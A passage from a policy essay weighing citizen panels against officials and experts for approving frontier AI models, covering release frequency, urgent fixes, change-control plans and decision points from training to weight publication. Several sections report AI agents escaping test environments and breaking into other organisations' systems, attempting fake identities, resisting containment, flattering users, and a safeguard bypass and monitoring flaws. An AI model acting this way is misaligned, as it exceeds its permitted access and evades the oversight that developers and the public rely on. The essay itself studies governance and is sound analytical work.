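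The panel could better handle models that change by capping the abilities allowed in each class and making every approval lapse after a fixed period. But strict caps would exclude more models, and frequent renewals would use up the time that the classes were supposed to save. Suppose companies present 20 models a year and four approved classes cover 15 of them, leaving five for individual hearings. If the classes expire every six months, the panel also holds eight renewal hearings a year, for a total of 13. If they expire every three months, it holds 16 renewal hearings, for a total of 21, which is one more than if it had reviewed every model individually.

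## The case for leaving the decision to officials and experts

Britain regulates embryo testing through Parliament and an appointed regulator, without choosing anybody by lot. Many people who want much tougher control of frontier models would regulate them the same way. They might let a citizen panel advise, but its risk limits and its vote on Osprey would not be binding.

Officials already decide how much risk is acceptable in other dangerous industries. In 1987, after a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inquiry's inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The agency did so the next year and revised the document in 1992. The agency said a large industrial site should not expose any member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, and it treated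 a chance below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If the risk falls between those figures, the company must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it was worth. These officials did much the same job as the panel would do in setting Osprey's limits in the spring, and their approach has lasted for decades.

### Who answers for a bad limit

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, took a similar view of frontier models on 18 November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from research and academic institutions. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and another is weak control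 over the use of models inside companies.

Suppose the spring panel's limit turns out to be too loose, and criminals use Osprey to shut down a network of hospitals. The forty members have gone home, so nobody can dismiss them, and it would be unfair to punish them for doing a public service. A minister who had set the same limit would have to defend it in Parliament and might lose the job, which should make ministers careful.

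A government can also adjust its other policies to fit the limit, which a panel that sets only the limit cannot do. The committee thinks no single measure would be enough, and describes five that may be needed together: laws against known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. If the government also stockpiled vaccines and made laboratories check who was ordering synthetic DNA, Osprey's help with a virus would be less dangerous and a looser limit might be reasonable.

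However, Parliament cannot hold a minister to a limit that no minister has set. The British science department does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in other departments' areas, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The AI Security Institute, which is part of that department, isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026) reports that Alex Sobel, who chairs Parliament's human rights committee, wants a single regulator to set and enforce AI policy.

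Elections are also a weak check on rare disasters. If a minister accepts a one in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, there is about a 95% chance that none will happen in a five-year term. The minister will probably never be held accountable for the mistake, while the economic benefits may arrive before the next election. The committee itself estimates those benefits at up to £38 billion of extra output a year. Panel members don't have to win elections, but they also face no penalty for being wrong.

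### A hazard scale written by agencies

An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give more of the work to specialists inside government. NIST, the federal standards agency, would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to set the safeguards each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

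Federal examiners would work inside AI companies, as they already do at large banks, and check safeguards while developers were still building the models. They would have full access to models and facilities but no say over content moderation or business decisions. Military AI would need independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

The proposal borrows from the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and from biosafety levels, which set the precautions laboratories take with different microbes. Scientists handle harmless strains of *E. coli* at level 1 and Ebola in sealed laboratories at level 4. Virologists can assign Ebola to level 4 without a citizens' assembly because they know how it spreads and how often it kills. Placing Osprey on a scale would also be mainly a job for specialists, though they know much less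 about AI models than about Ebola.

But biosafety levels don't determine whether a city should have an Ebola laboratory at all. Cambridge faced that kind of question in 1977, when it allowed DNA experiments at the third federal containment level but banned those at the fourth. The American framework requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, but it doesn't set a level at which nobody may build one. A citizen panel could use the agencies' scale to choose that level, which would make it easier to set criteria in advance.

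Agencies have one advantage over a citizen panel because they can study secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, which a government would hesitate to show to a panel of forty citizens. But that secrecy can leave the public unable to judge officials' decisions. In mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the White House's unpublished testing framework covered or who was allowed to read it, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026).

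### Lafont and Landemore on deference

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to panels chosen by lot on different grounds. She accepts that ordinary people can understand the evidence, but she is concerned for everyone who isn't on the panel.

When the forty members are drawn, their opinions roughly match the country's. They then spend days questioning witnesses, and some change their minds, which is much of the point of holding a panel. By the time they vote, their views may no longer reflect the public's. Suppose 60% of the public would refuse Osprey, but the panel approves it by 26 votes to 14. A woman who opposes the release has no reason to assume that the hearings would have changed her mind. She didn't choose the members, doesn't know what they stand for and can't vote them out.

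Lafont calls letting a citizen panel decide blind deference, because other citizens must accept the decision without any control over the panel's members. Elected politicians also decide things that most voters never study, but they campaign on stated aims and voters can remove them.

Hélène Landemore defends panels in *Open Democracy* (2020), arguing that every large society needs some deference and that elections give voters little control over particular laws. She would make the deference less blind by having panels work in public, letting other citizens contribute ideas and allowing them to demand a referendum. In her view, a fair sample does not have authority merely because it is fair, so the wider public should first agree to give it power, for example by majority vote.

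Her reply works better for limits set in advance. A country could hold one referendum on a short list of limits, and the campaign would give everyone a chance to hear the arguments, but it could not hold a referendum on each of 20 models a year. Some of the evidence about Osprey might also be too dangerous to publish, so the woman who opposed its release could not check the panel's reasons. Lafont's objection is therefore more serious for a panel that approves each model.

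The objection also does little to support rule by experts. Lafont makes the same criticism of proposals to let the most knowledgeable people decide, because everyone else would have to defer to them blindly. It would also apply to an agency that set hazard levels no elected politician had to defend. Her argument better supports the MPs' position, under which Parliament can question whoever decides.

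### What surveyed experts want

Experts don't generally want governments to decide alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report the views of 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society. They invited 379 people, most of them from a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. In autumn 2024 the participants rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). Between 126 and 128 people rated each of the five statements about who should set thresholds.

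| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder panels, for example of governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The third statement was "Thresholds should be set solely by governments", so an expert who, like the MPs, wanted ministers to decide after taking advice might well have disagreed with it. The popular alternative, a stakeholder panel, differs from a sortition panel because it has seats for AI companies and campaign groups, which have an interest in the result. The questionnaire had no statement about citizens chosen by lot.

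The same experts agreed strongly (+1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. This is a good argument for giving the job to people without a stake, but the experts valued the public's input least, rating it +0.66, compared with +1.43 for academic and research institutions and +1.12 for AI companies. Some warned that the public may not know enough about the technology to contribute much.

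The OECD also ran an open online consultation with 45 participants. Twelve stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation. The participants included prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion.

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures. In all four risk areas, more than 60% supported incident reporting, as well as risk assessments and outside audits before release. This is strong support for letting outsiders check a company's work, but it doesn't settle who should set the limit that auditors check against. Both surveys took place before AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, and those incidents may have changed some experts' minds.

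### Value judgements that look technical

Defenders of citizen panels reply that experts cannot set a limit without making value judgements, and may not admit to making them. American agencies, for example, had to decide how much risk from toxic substances to allow, which no experiment can settle. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that the agencies presented these policy choices as scientific findings, which helped them avoid defending the choices.

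In 1973 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that drug residues in meat be considered safe if they posed a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in 100 million. The final rule, in 1977, set the limit at one in a million, a hundred times looser. Toxicologists could estimate the risk from a residue, but they could not determine scientifically which limit was right.

Companies make similar choices when they test models. Suppose five of every 100 models are dangerous and evaluators must choose a pass mark for a test of weapons knowledge. A strict mark would hold back all five dangerous models and 20 harmless ones, while a looser mark would hold back three dangerous models and four harmless ones. The strict mark would therefore delay 16 more harmless models to stop two more dangerous ones. Staff at Osprey's developer may sincerely see this as a technical decision, but they work for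 a company that loses money with every delay.

Officials can answer part of this criticism by being open. The Health and Safety Executive published its figures and its reasons, so people could object to them. Layfield had also said that the public's opinions should underlie the evaluation of risk. But openness only shows the public whose values officials used. If most people would have chosen a stricter figure, they still have to persuade a minister to change it.

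### Panels that advise, set the agenda or decide

Many people who oppose a binding panel would accept one with less power. An advisory panel, such as the EPFL assembly in Switzerland, makes recommendations that officials may ignore. An agenda-setting panel can force politicians to respond to its proposals, but they may still reject them. A binding panel's decision takes effect without their agreement. Both designs for frontier models are binding.

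Since 2019, East Belgium, a small German-speaking region, has had a council of 24 citizens that chooses topics for assemblies drawn by lot. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any refusal. Ireland gave the final decision to voters. Its assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and a parliamentary committee studied the proposals. In a referendum the next year, about 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban.

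Lafont would welcome panels like these because she thinks they can challenge a government that ignores the public, or alert people to an issue they have barely noticed. The Irish arrangement also avoids blind deference, because the whole electorate hears the arguments and decides.

The MPs' wording leaves room for advisory and agenda-setting panels, since it requires only that the decision "ultimately" rest with government. But their inquiry has so far relied on people closer to the industry. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's first session heard evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four AI companies, then the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The American framework gives citizens no role, but its agencies could easily ask a panel for advice on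 the hazard scale.

An agenda-setting panel could make it clear who was responsible for a limit. If the panel recommended a yearly risk of no more than one in 100,000 for each model and the minister preferred one in 10,000, the law could require the minister to publish reasons and win a vote in Parliament before adopting the higher limit. Voters would then know who had accepted ten times the risk. A government with a large majority could still win that vote every time, which is the main reason to want a panel with binding limits.

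## Can a panel keep pace with releases and urgent fixes?

A panel whose limits bind companies has to decide while its decision still matters, which in 2026 could mean within weeks. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, then its most capable model, on 13 October. On 1 December it announced that from 15 December it would send all Argon requests to a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, so Argon will have been available for nine weeks. If a panel had delayed the launch for five weeks of hearings and Google had kept the same end date, customers would have had Argon for four weeks.

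### Launches and smaller changes in 2026

How many cases a panel would face depends on what counts as a release. A workable rule is to count one case for each day on which a company first offered customers any new model that mainly writes text or code. Models that a company launches together usually have a lot in common, so a panel could review them together. The rule excludes models for images, video, speech, music and robots, as well as the later promotion of a preview to a finished product.

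By this rule, OpenAI launched 24 new models on 17 days. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives the dates up to 5 November, and endoflife.date, a volunteer-run table, adds the two GPT-6.2 models of 17 November. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list 16 models on 13 days up to 9 November. Google launched at least 13 models on 11 days, including three in November that appear in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. The three companies had at least 41 launch days, or about one every eight days. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would add more.

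Most of these launches were of cheaper or faster models, and only about 15 brought a new model at the top of a company's range. But a panel that reviewed only those would miss four launches of specialist OpenAI models, two for biology and two for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI gave these only to customers it had approved, and a panel worried about weapons would most want to see models of this kind. Including them brings the total to about 19 launches.

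Companies also change models after launch. OpenAI's changelog lists eight changes to existing language models in 2026: six replacements of the model behind its everyday chat service and two repairs to the way models read images. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which cover ChatGPT, add four more. On 10 January the company shortened the time its GPT-5.2 model spent thinking before it answered, and on 22 January it rewrote the instructions that give the model its personality. It cut thinking time again on 3 February. The next day it reversed part of the January cut, which it had made by accident 25 days earlier. In total, there were 12 smaller changes for 17 launches, or about 0.7 per launch.

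The real number is certainly higher, because companies don't publish everything. For example, Anthropic added a safety filter to its Fable 5 model in June, but its platform notes mention only that customers could use the model again.

Some changes give a model more freedom without altering the model. In October OpenAI let agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) schedule follow-up work for themselves. It also let customers have a model, instead of a person, decide whether an agent may take an action that needs permission. Anthropic let an agent write a program that runs many other agents in the background. None of these changes counts as a release, but a panel concerned about losing control of AI might care more about them than about a faster chatbot.

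### How long panels take and what they cost

The OECD keeps a database of panels convened by public authorities, which had recorded 716 cases in 28 countries by 2023. Its detailed averages date from 2020, when the most common type, the citizens' jury or citizens' panel, made up 41% of cases and met for an average of 4.1 days spread over five weeks. The six citizens' assemblies in the 2020 data were larger and much slower, with an average of 90 members who met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks.

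More recent panels also differ greatly in length. The EPFL assembly on AI met for four days in 2025. A French assembly on the end of life, with 184 members, met for 27 days over about 16 weeks between December 2022 and April 2023.

The OECD counts weeks from the first meeting to the last, which leaves out the time needed to invite and draw members. A standing panel could recruit ahead of time. Most of the weeks it counts are gaps between weekend meetings, which let people with jobs take part and give experts time to answer questions. A jury that sat on consecutive days, as trial juries do, could finish in a week, but its members would have less time to think or to ask for more evidence.

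The cost of a panel also varies widely. Britain's climate assembly of 2020 cost about £520,000 for 108 members and six weekends, or roughly £400 per member per day. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate cost about €5.4 million for 150 members and some 21 days, or roughly €1,700 per member per day. At those rates, a panel of 40 that met for 4.1 days would cost between £66,000 and €280,000, and hearing all 41 launches would cost between £2.7 million and €11.5 million a year. Small panels may cost more per head, because organisers pay for experts and facilitators regardless of group size. Even so, companies with revenues above $500 million could easily afford a levy of that size.

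### How many panels would have to sit

The average number of panels sitting at once is the number of cases in a year times the weeks each one takes, divided by 52. If a panel spends five weeks on each of 41 launches, the total is 205 panel-weeks a year, or about four panels sitting at once. The table applies the same calculation to other rules.

| What needs approval | Cases a year | Panel-weeks | Panels sitting at once |
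|---|---|---|---|
| Top models and specialist models | 19 | 95 | 1.8 |
| Every launch | 41 | 205 | 3.9 |
| Every launch, plus smaller changes at OpenAI's published rate | 70 | 350 | 6.7 |
| Every launch, plus ten smaller changes for each | 451 | 2,255 | 43.4 |

The first three rows are manageable. If every panel had 40 new members, 41 launches would need 1,640 people. At the response rate EPFL got in Switzerland, organisers would have to send about 287,000 letters, which is not many for a country of 60 million. The last row would be harder to manage, since no country has run 43 panels on one subject at the same time. Whether the system could keep pace would depend almost entirely on how the law treated small changes.

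Launches are also unevenly spread over the year. The three companies had one launch between them in January and eight in September, including three in the first three days. If each September case had taken five weeks, eight panels would have been sitting at the same time in early October, competing for the same few independent experts. An organiser would need about twice the average capacity or have to let a queue form.

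One full-time panel could in principle review every launch, because 41 cases at 4.1 days each come to 168 days a year. But few people could leave a job or a small child for that long, and those who could would not be a representative sample of the public. After a year, the panel members would also know the companies' staff well, which could make them less independent.

Five weeks of hearings would delay a release by only about five days if they began when American officials got their 30 days of voluntary early access. But the developer would still be adjusting the model during the hearings, so the panel might approve a slightly different version from the one customers received.

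If a panel sets criteria in advance, no launch has to wait for a hearing. Even a full assembly every year would occupy one panel for less than the whole year. But an assembly that had opened in January 2026 and taken the average 47 weeks would have reported in late November, after nearly all the year's launches. By then, most of the models its members had studied in the first sessions would have had successors. It would be faster to hold one long assembly, followed by a five-week jury each year to revise its limits.

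### A bad update and a recalled model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them when they were angry or had poor ideas. OpenAI rewrote the model's instructions on the night of the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later said that some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that its formal tests and trials with users had looked good. The update was one of several to GPT-4o's personality in a single year.

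A panel might not have prevented this, because the update had good test results and would have looked like a minor change of tone. But if the law had also required approval for the repair, the flattering version would have stayed in place throughout a five-week hearing, in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The case of Fable 5 in June 2026 was harder. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off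 for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

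Anthropic argues that the danger was small, because much weaker models could find the same flaws and reproduce the exploit. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Either way, the government acted three days after the launch, and a panel that meets over five weeks could not have acted that quickly.

A panel could have had more say over the model's return. If the panel had taken five weeks to approve the filter after Anthropic finished it, Fable 5 would have been off for nearly eight weeks instead of 19 days. The delay would have deprived users of a useful tool, including people who were using Mythos 5 to protect software, but it would not have left a dangerous model running. A slow decision does more harm when the faulty model is still in use, as GPT-4o was.

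The repair also involved deciding how much ordinary work to block for extra safety, since the new filter interrupts more harmless programming work than the old one did. That is a question about values, which a panel could reasonably settle in advance or review afterwards.

### When a repair should wait

Suppose a fault in Osprey harms 100 people every day until the developer repairs it. Suppose also that one repair in 50 brings in a new danger that nobody intended. If the panel must approve repairs first, 100 people are harmed on each day of the hearing. If the repair goes ahead while the panel considers it, the average daily harm is one-fiftieth of whatever the new danger would cause. Waiting is better only if the new danger would harm more than 5,000 people a day. In general, with h for the daily harm from the fault, q for the share of repairs that bring in a new danger and x for the daily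 harm from that danger, waiting is better when

q × x > h.

The length of the hearing does not affect the comparison, because both harms last equally long. The calculation overstates the benefit of waiting, because it assumes the panel would always notice the new danger.

For most faults, the company should therefore release the repair before the panel reviews it. The exception is a repair that could add an ability such as help with making a pandemic virus, where x might be in the millions and even a very small q would be too high. A rule that let through anything a company called an urgent fix would take account of urgency but ignore what the repair could add.

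A genuine bug fix can also make a model more capable. On 25 September, three days after launching GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI corrected a fault in how they processed images. The fix probably did no harm, but it also made the models better at operating a computer, and OpenAI advised customers who relied on images to rerun their evaluations.

### Sorting changes by size

The simplest remedy is to send different changes by different routes. For Osprey there might be three:

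- The developer may at once switch off a feature, tighten a safeguard or restore a version the panel has already approved, and must tell the panel the same day.
- It may make other small changes after rerunning an agreed set of tests, if no score for a dangerous ability rises by more than a fixed margin. Any five panel members can demand a hearing.
- It must get full approval for everything else, including new tools and permission to run unattended for longer.

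The first route would have covered OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o and the new filter on Fable 5. It resembles the ethics boards' exception for immediate hazards but also requires that the change not give the model any new ability.

The second route depends on test scores rather than the company's description of the change, because companies would tend to call their changes minor. The margin has to be measured from the version the panel last approved. Suppose Osprey may gain up to three points on a test of weapons knowledge without a hearing, and the developer makes five updates that add two points each. Every update would pass if it were compared only with the version before it, even though the second would already be four points above the approved version and the fifth would be ten points above it.

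Sorting fails when nobody knows a change has happened. OpenAI could not have reported its accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time before it noticed the mistake. The law could require developers to rerun the tests on the live model every week, whether or not they believed they had changed it. Automatic monitoring has caught problems before. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in responses flagged for their content.

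The scores would also have to cover the harms the panel cared about. A test of weapons knowledge, for example, would not have detected GPT-4o's flattery.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

American regulators of medical devices faced a similar problem with software that its makers want to keep improving. A company normally has to apply again if it changes an approved device in a way that could affect its safety. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make changes that follow the plan without a new application.

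In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks companies for three things. A company first describes the specific changes it expects to make. It then explains how it will make and check each one, including the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, the tests the software must pass and how it will tell users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the checks will control the risks.

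For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might expect hospitals to buy new scanners that produce slightly different images. The plan might let the maker release a version retrained on images from those scanners, provided that the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on scans kept aside for testing. If the maker later wants the program to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again, because that is a new use.

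Osprey's developer could bring a similar plan to its main hearing. The plan might allow a year of updates to the model's tone, languages, speed and accuracy with images. An outside evaluator would run the tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and evading human control on each update, and the developer could release it only if every score stayed below a ceiling the panel had approved. The panel would spend perhaps half a day on the plan instead of five weeks on each update. At ten updates per launch, this would remove 410 hearings a year, or the work of about 39 panels.

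A stroke program does one job, so its maker knows which errors to look for. Osprey does thousands of jobs, and an update intended to improve its Portuguese could change something nobody thought to test. The plan would have to be narrower than the companies would like, and an unexpected result on any test should suspend it until the panel had looked again. This remedy also mixes the two designs, because the panel still approves Osprey itself but, for updates, sets criteria that others apply.

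### A lighter review for similar models

Many of the 41 launches were of smaller versions of models already on sale. The European Union's Code of Practice asks companies to bring in independent outside evaluators, but lets them skip this for such a model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already assessed and found acceptable.

The company has to show that the new model does not create a materially different way of causing serious harm, and that it scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on quick tests of dangerous abilities. The company must also know of no difference in the model's design, tools or safeguards that would make it more dangerous. If any of these conditions fails, the company has to carry out the normal evaluation.

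A panel could use the same comparison, with a model it had already approved as the reference. If Osprey had passed a full hearing, Osprey Mini would need only a short check by a few members. If this had applied to every 2026 launch except the top and specialist models, full hearings would have fallen from 41 to 19, and the number of panels sitting at once from about four to two.

Under the European code, the company itself judges the similarity, and the Commission's AI Office can question that judgment later. A citizen panel would need someone independent to do this, because a developer facing a five-week hearing has a strong reason to find its new model similar to the old one. Two models with the same scores can carry different risks. If Osprey Mini cost a fiftieth as much to use, an attacker could run fifty copies for the price of one, and many more people would have access to it. So the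 check would have to compare price and expected use as well as ability.

### Acting first and reviewing later

Some emergencies will not fit any route. Suppose criminals find a way to make Osprey attack hospital computers, and the only quick repair is to give its safety filter access to new tools. The change adds an ability, but waiting would leave the hospitals exposed. The law could let the developer or officials act at once, within limits a panel had set beforehand, as Xiyue's essay on citizens' assemblies proposes for emergencies. Whoever acted would notify the panel within a day. A small group of members on call would then decide within a week whether the change could stay for now, and the full panel would review it within five weeks.

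British law has a comparable procedure for epidemics. A minister can bring regulations into force immediately, but they lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. The government used this power for the first Covid lockdown in England, which became law on 26 March 2020. MPs debated the rules on 4 May, more than five weeks later.

By then, a vote against the rules would have caused great confusion. A panel reviewing a change to Osprey would face the same pressure, since thousands of businesses might already depend on the new version. Its review would mean more if the change lapsed unless the panel voted to keep it, and if the developer had to keep the previous version ready to restore. Neither condition would work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

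## Training, internal use or release: where a panel could decide

A panel that could vote only on releases would have had no say over several of the worst AI incidents of 2026, because they happened during the companies' own tests.

### Incidents during testing

In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists similar events elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed three cases, which it had not noticed at the time, in which models taking its hacking tests reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. In August the press reported that one of Meta's models had done much the same. Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including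 attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

In Osprey's life cycle, most of these tests would take place between the end of training and general release. The problems with Fable 5's safeguards, by contrast, were found after Anthropic had put the model on sale. A panel that approved general releases could have delayed Fable 5, but it would have learned about the Hugging Face break-in only after it became public.

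A vote on internal deployment might not have prevented the break-in either. OpenAI would presumably have told the panel that its test environment was secure, and forty citizens could not have found the weakness by reading a file. But they could have required outsiders to check the environment first, and there is some evidence that such checks work. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had one employee spend three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and the employee found several flaws the company had not known about. One could have left much of the agents' activity unmonitored, and METR thought it would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's internal systems.

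A panel with doubts about a model would probably ask for more tests. Several incidents began during tests of hacking ability, so the additional tests could create a risk of their own, and the panel would have to set conditions for running them safely.

### Models that may never go on sale

Some models are never released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told the news site Axios, which published the story, that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

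Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the story is weak evidence of how many staff share these fears. There is better evidence that companies use strong models they don't intend to sell. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trained but did not intend to release.

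If a law required approval only for release, a panel would never see Model 2. The law might also give companies a reason to keep more models internal. Suppose Osprey's developer had to wait five weeks to sell Osprey but could use it internally at once. Its engineers would have the best model available while hospitals and small companies went without it, and the dangers of internal use would remain. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

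People outside the companies have also argued for moving the main check earlier. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested relying less on public release as the main safety check, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as releases. The evaluator Apollo Research, in its primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), urged companies to test models for scheming before using them internally. Scheming means secretly working against the developer to pursue aims the developer did not intend.

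Delay matters especially when a model helps to build its successors. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days later. If Osprey had been one of those models, a panel relying on the review would have learned of the possible crossing only after staff had worked with Osprey for 16 weeks. By then, staff might have used it to design the next model.

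A decision at release is still the best chance to limit what customers can do with a model. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra widely but would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A general release without limits would have offered millions of people abilities that until then only OpenAI's staff and testers could have misused.

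### Before training, there is little to judge

A panel that decided before training would not be too late, but it would know much less. The file on Osprey would list the number of chips, the budget, the kinds of training data and the previous model's test results. Evaluators would not yet have a model to test. Engineers can use earlier models to forecast fairly well how accurately Osprey will predict text, but they cannot forecast nearly as well whether it will be able to plan a break-in or help someone grow a virus.

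The file on Heron, the rival model, would look much the same. Members would have few grounds for approving one model and refusing the other, so their separate votes would amount to a single policy on training large models. Some of the insiders in Mills's story want such a policy and say companies should stop training new models entirely, because researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced ones. A panel could judge that argument without a file on Osprey, so it would make more sense to consider it once, when setting criteria in advance, than to repeat the debate for every training run.

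Before training, a panel could more usefully examine the company than the model. It could ask whether thieves could copy the weights, whether anyone would test copies of the model during training, and who had the authority to stop the run. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. A company can find and fix poor security before it knows what the new model will be able to do.

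The panel could also let training start on condition that evaluators test saved copies along the way, for example after one-eighth, one-quarter and one-half of the planned computing power has been used. Engineers could keep training during these tests, but pausing for a hearing would leave the chips idle. If the chips cost $5 million a day, an invented figure, a five-week pause would cost $175 million. The panel would therefore have to decide beforehand which test results should stop the run. A dangerous ability could still appear after the last test, when half of the training would remain.

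The panel could hold fewer hearings by reviewing only large increases in the size of training runs. Suppose a company needs approval only for a run at least three times as large as the biggest one the panel has approved for it. Its runs could then grow a hundredfold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations, with four hearings, at 3, 9, 27 and 81 times the starting size. But better training methods can also make a model more capable. Mills names reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests, as one of the techniques behind the recent rapid gains. A run too small to require a hearing could therefore produce an unusually dangerous model.

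### Eight points compared

The table compares the points at which a panel could act. The launch count for general release comes from the companies' announcements. Most of the other entries on frequency and time are rough estimates.

| Decision point | Evidence by then | Outsiders who can see it | How often it comes up | Time to decide | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned computing power | size and cost of the run, results from older models | chip suppliers, data-centre owners | a few times a year per company | months | yes, cheaply at first |
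| Start of a training run | the same, plus plans for training and security | usually few or none | a few large runs a year per company, and many small ones | weeks, if the hearing starts early | yes, by deleting the weights, unless someone has stolen them |
| Jump in scale | the same, plus the trend across earlier runs | usually few or none | perhaps every year or two per company | weeks or months | the same as for any training run |
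| First internal deployment | first full tests of the model itself | evaluators the company has invited | unknown, because many versions never go on sale | days | partly: it can withdraw the model, but not the code, data or successors the model helped to make |
| Limited release | fuller tests, experience of internal use | trusted partners, sometimes government testers | several times a year | weeks | mostly, by ending partners' access |
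| General release | the same, plus partners' experience | everyone | 41 launch days in 2026 at three companies | days or weeks | partly: it can switch off the model, but harm may already have happened |
| Publication of weights | the same, plus experience of hosted use, if any | everyone | rare at OpenAI and Anthropic, common among Chinese developers | months | no |
| Return to service after an incident | the fault, and tests of the repair | investigators, sometimes governments | a few times a year | days or weeks | yes, by switching off the model again |

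Hearings would be very difficult to use for first internal deployment. Staff want to use a new model within days, and if every exploratory version needed a vote, the panel might face more cases than at any other stage. Criteria set in advance fit this stage better, because an evaluator inside the company could check each version against them. The panel would then need a hearing only for a version that failed the check or raised an issue the criteria did not cover.

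### Publishing weights and restarting models

A hearing suits the publication of weights much better. The company can first offer the model on its own computers, which would give the panel evidence from real use, and waiting seldom puts anyone in danger. Once weights are published, however, nobody can recall them. Suppose that four out of 100 models have a dangerous ability that the tests missed, and that six months of hosted use would reveal three of the four. Publishing all the weights at once would release all four dangerous models, while waiting six months would release only one but delay the 96 harmless ones.

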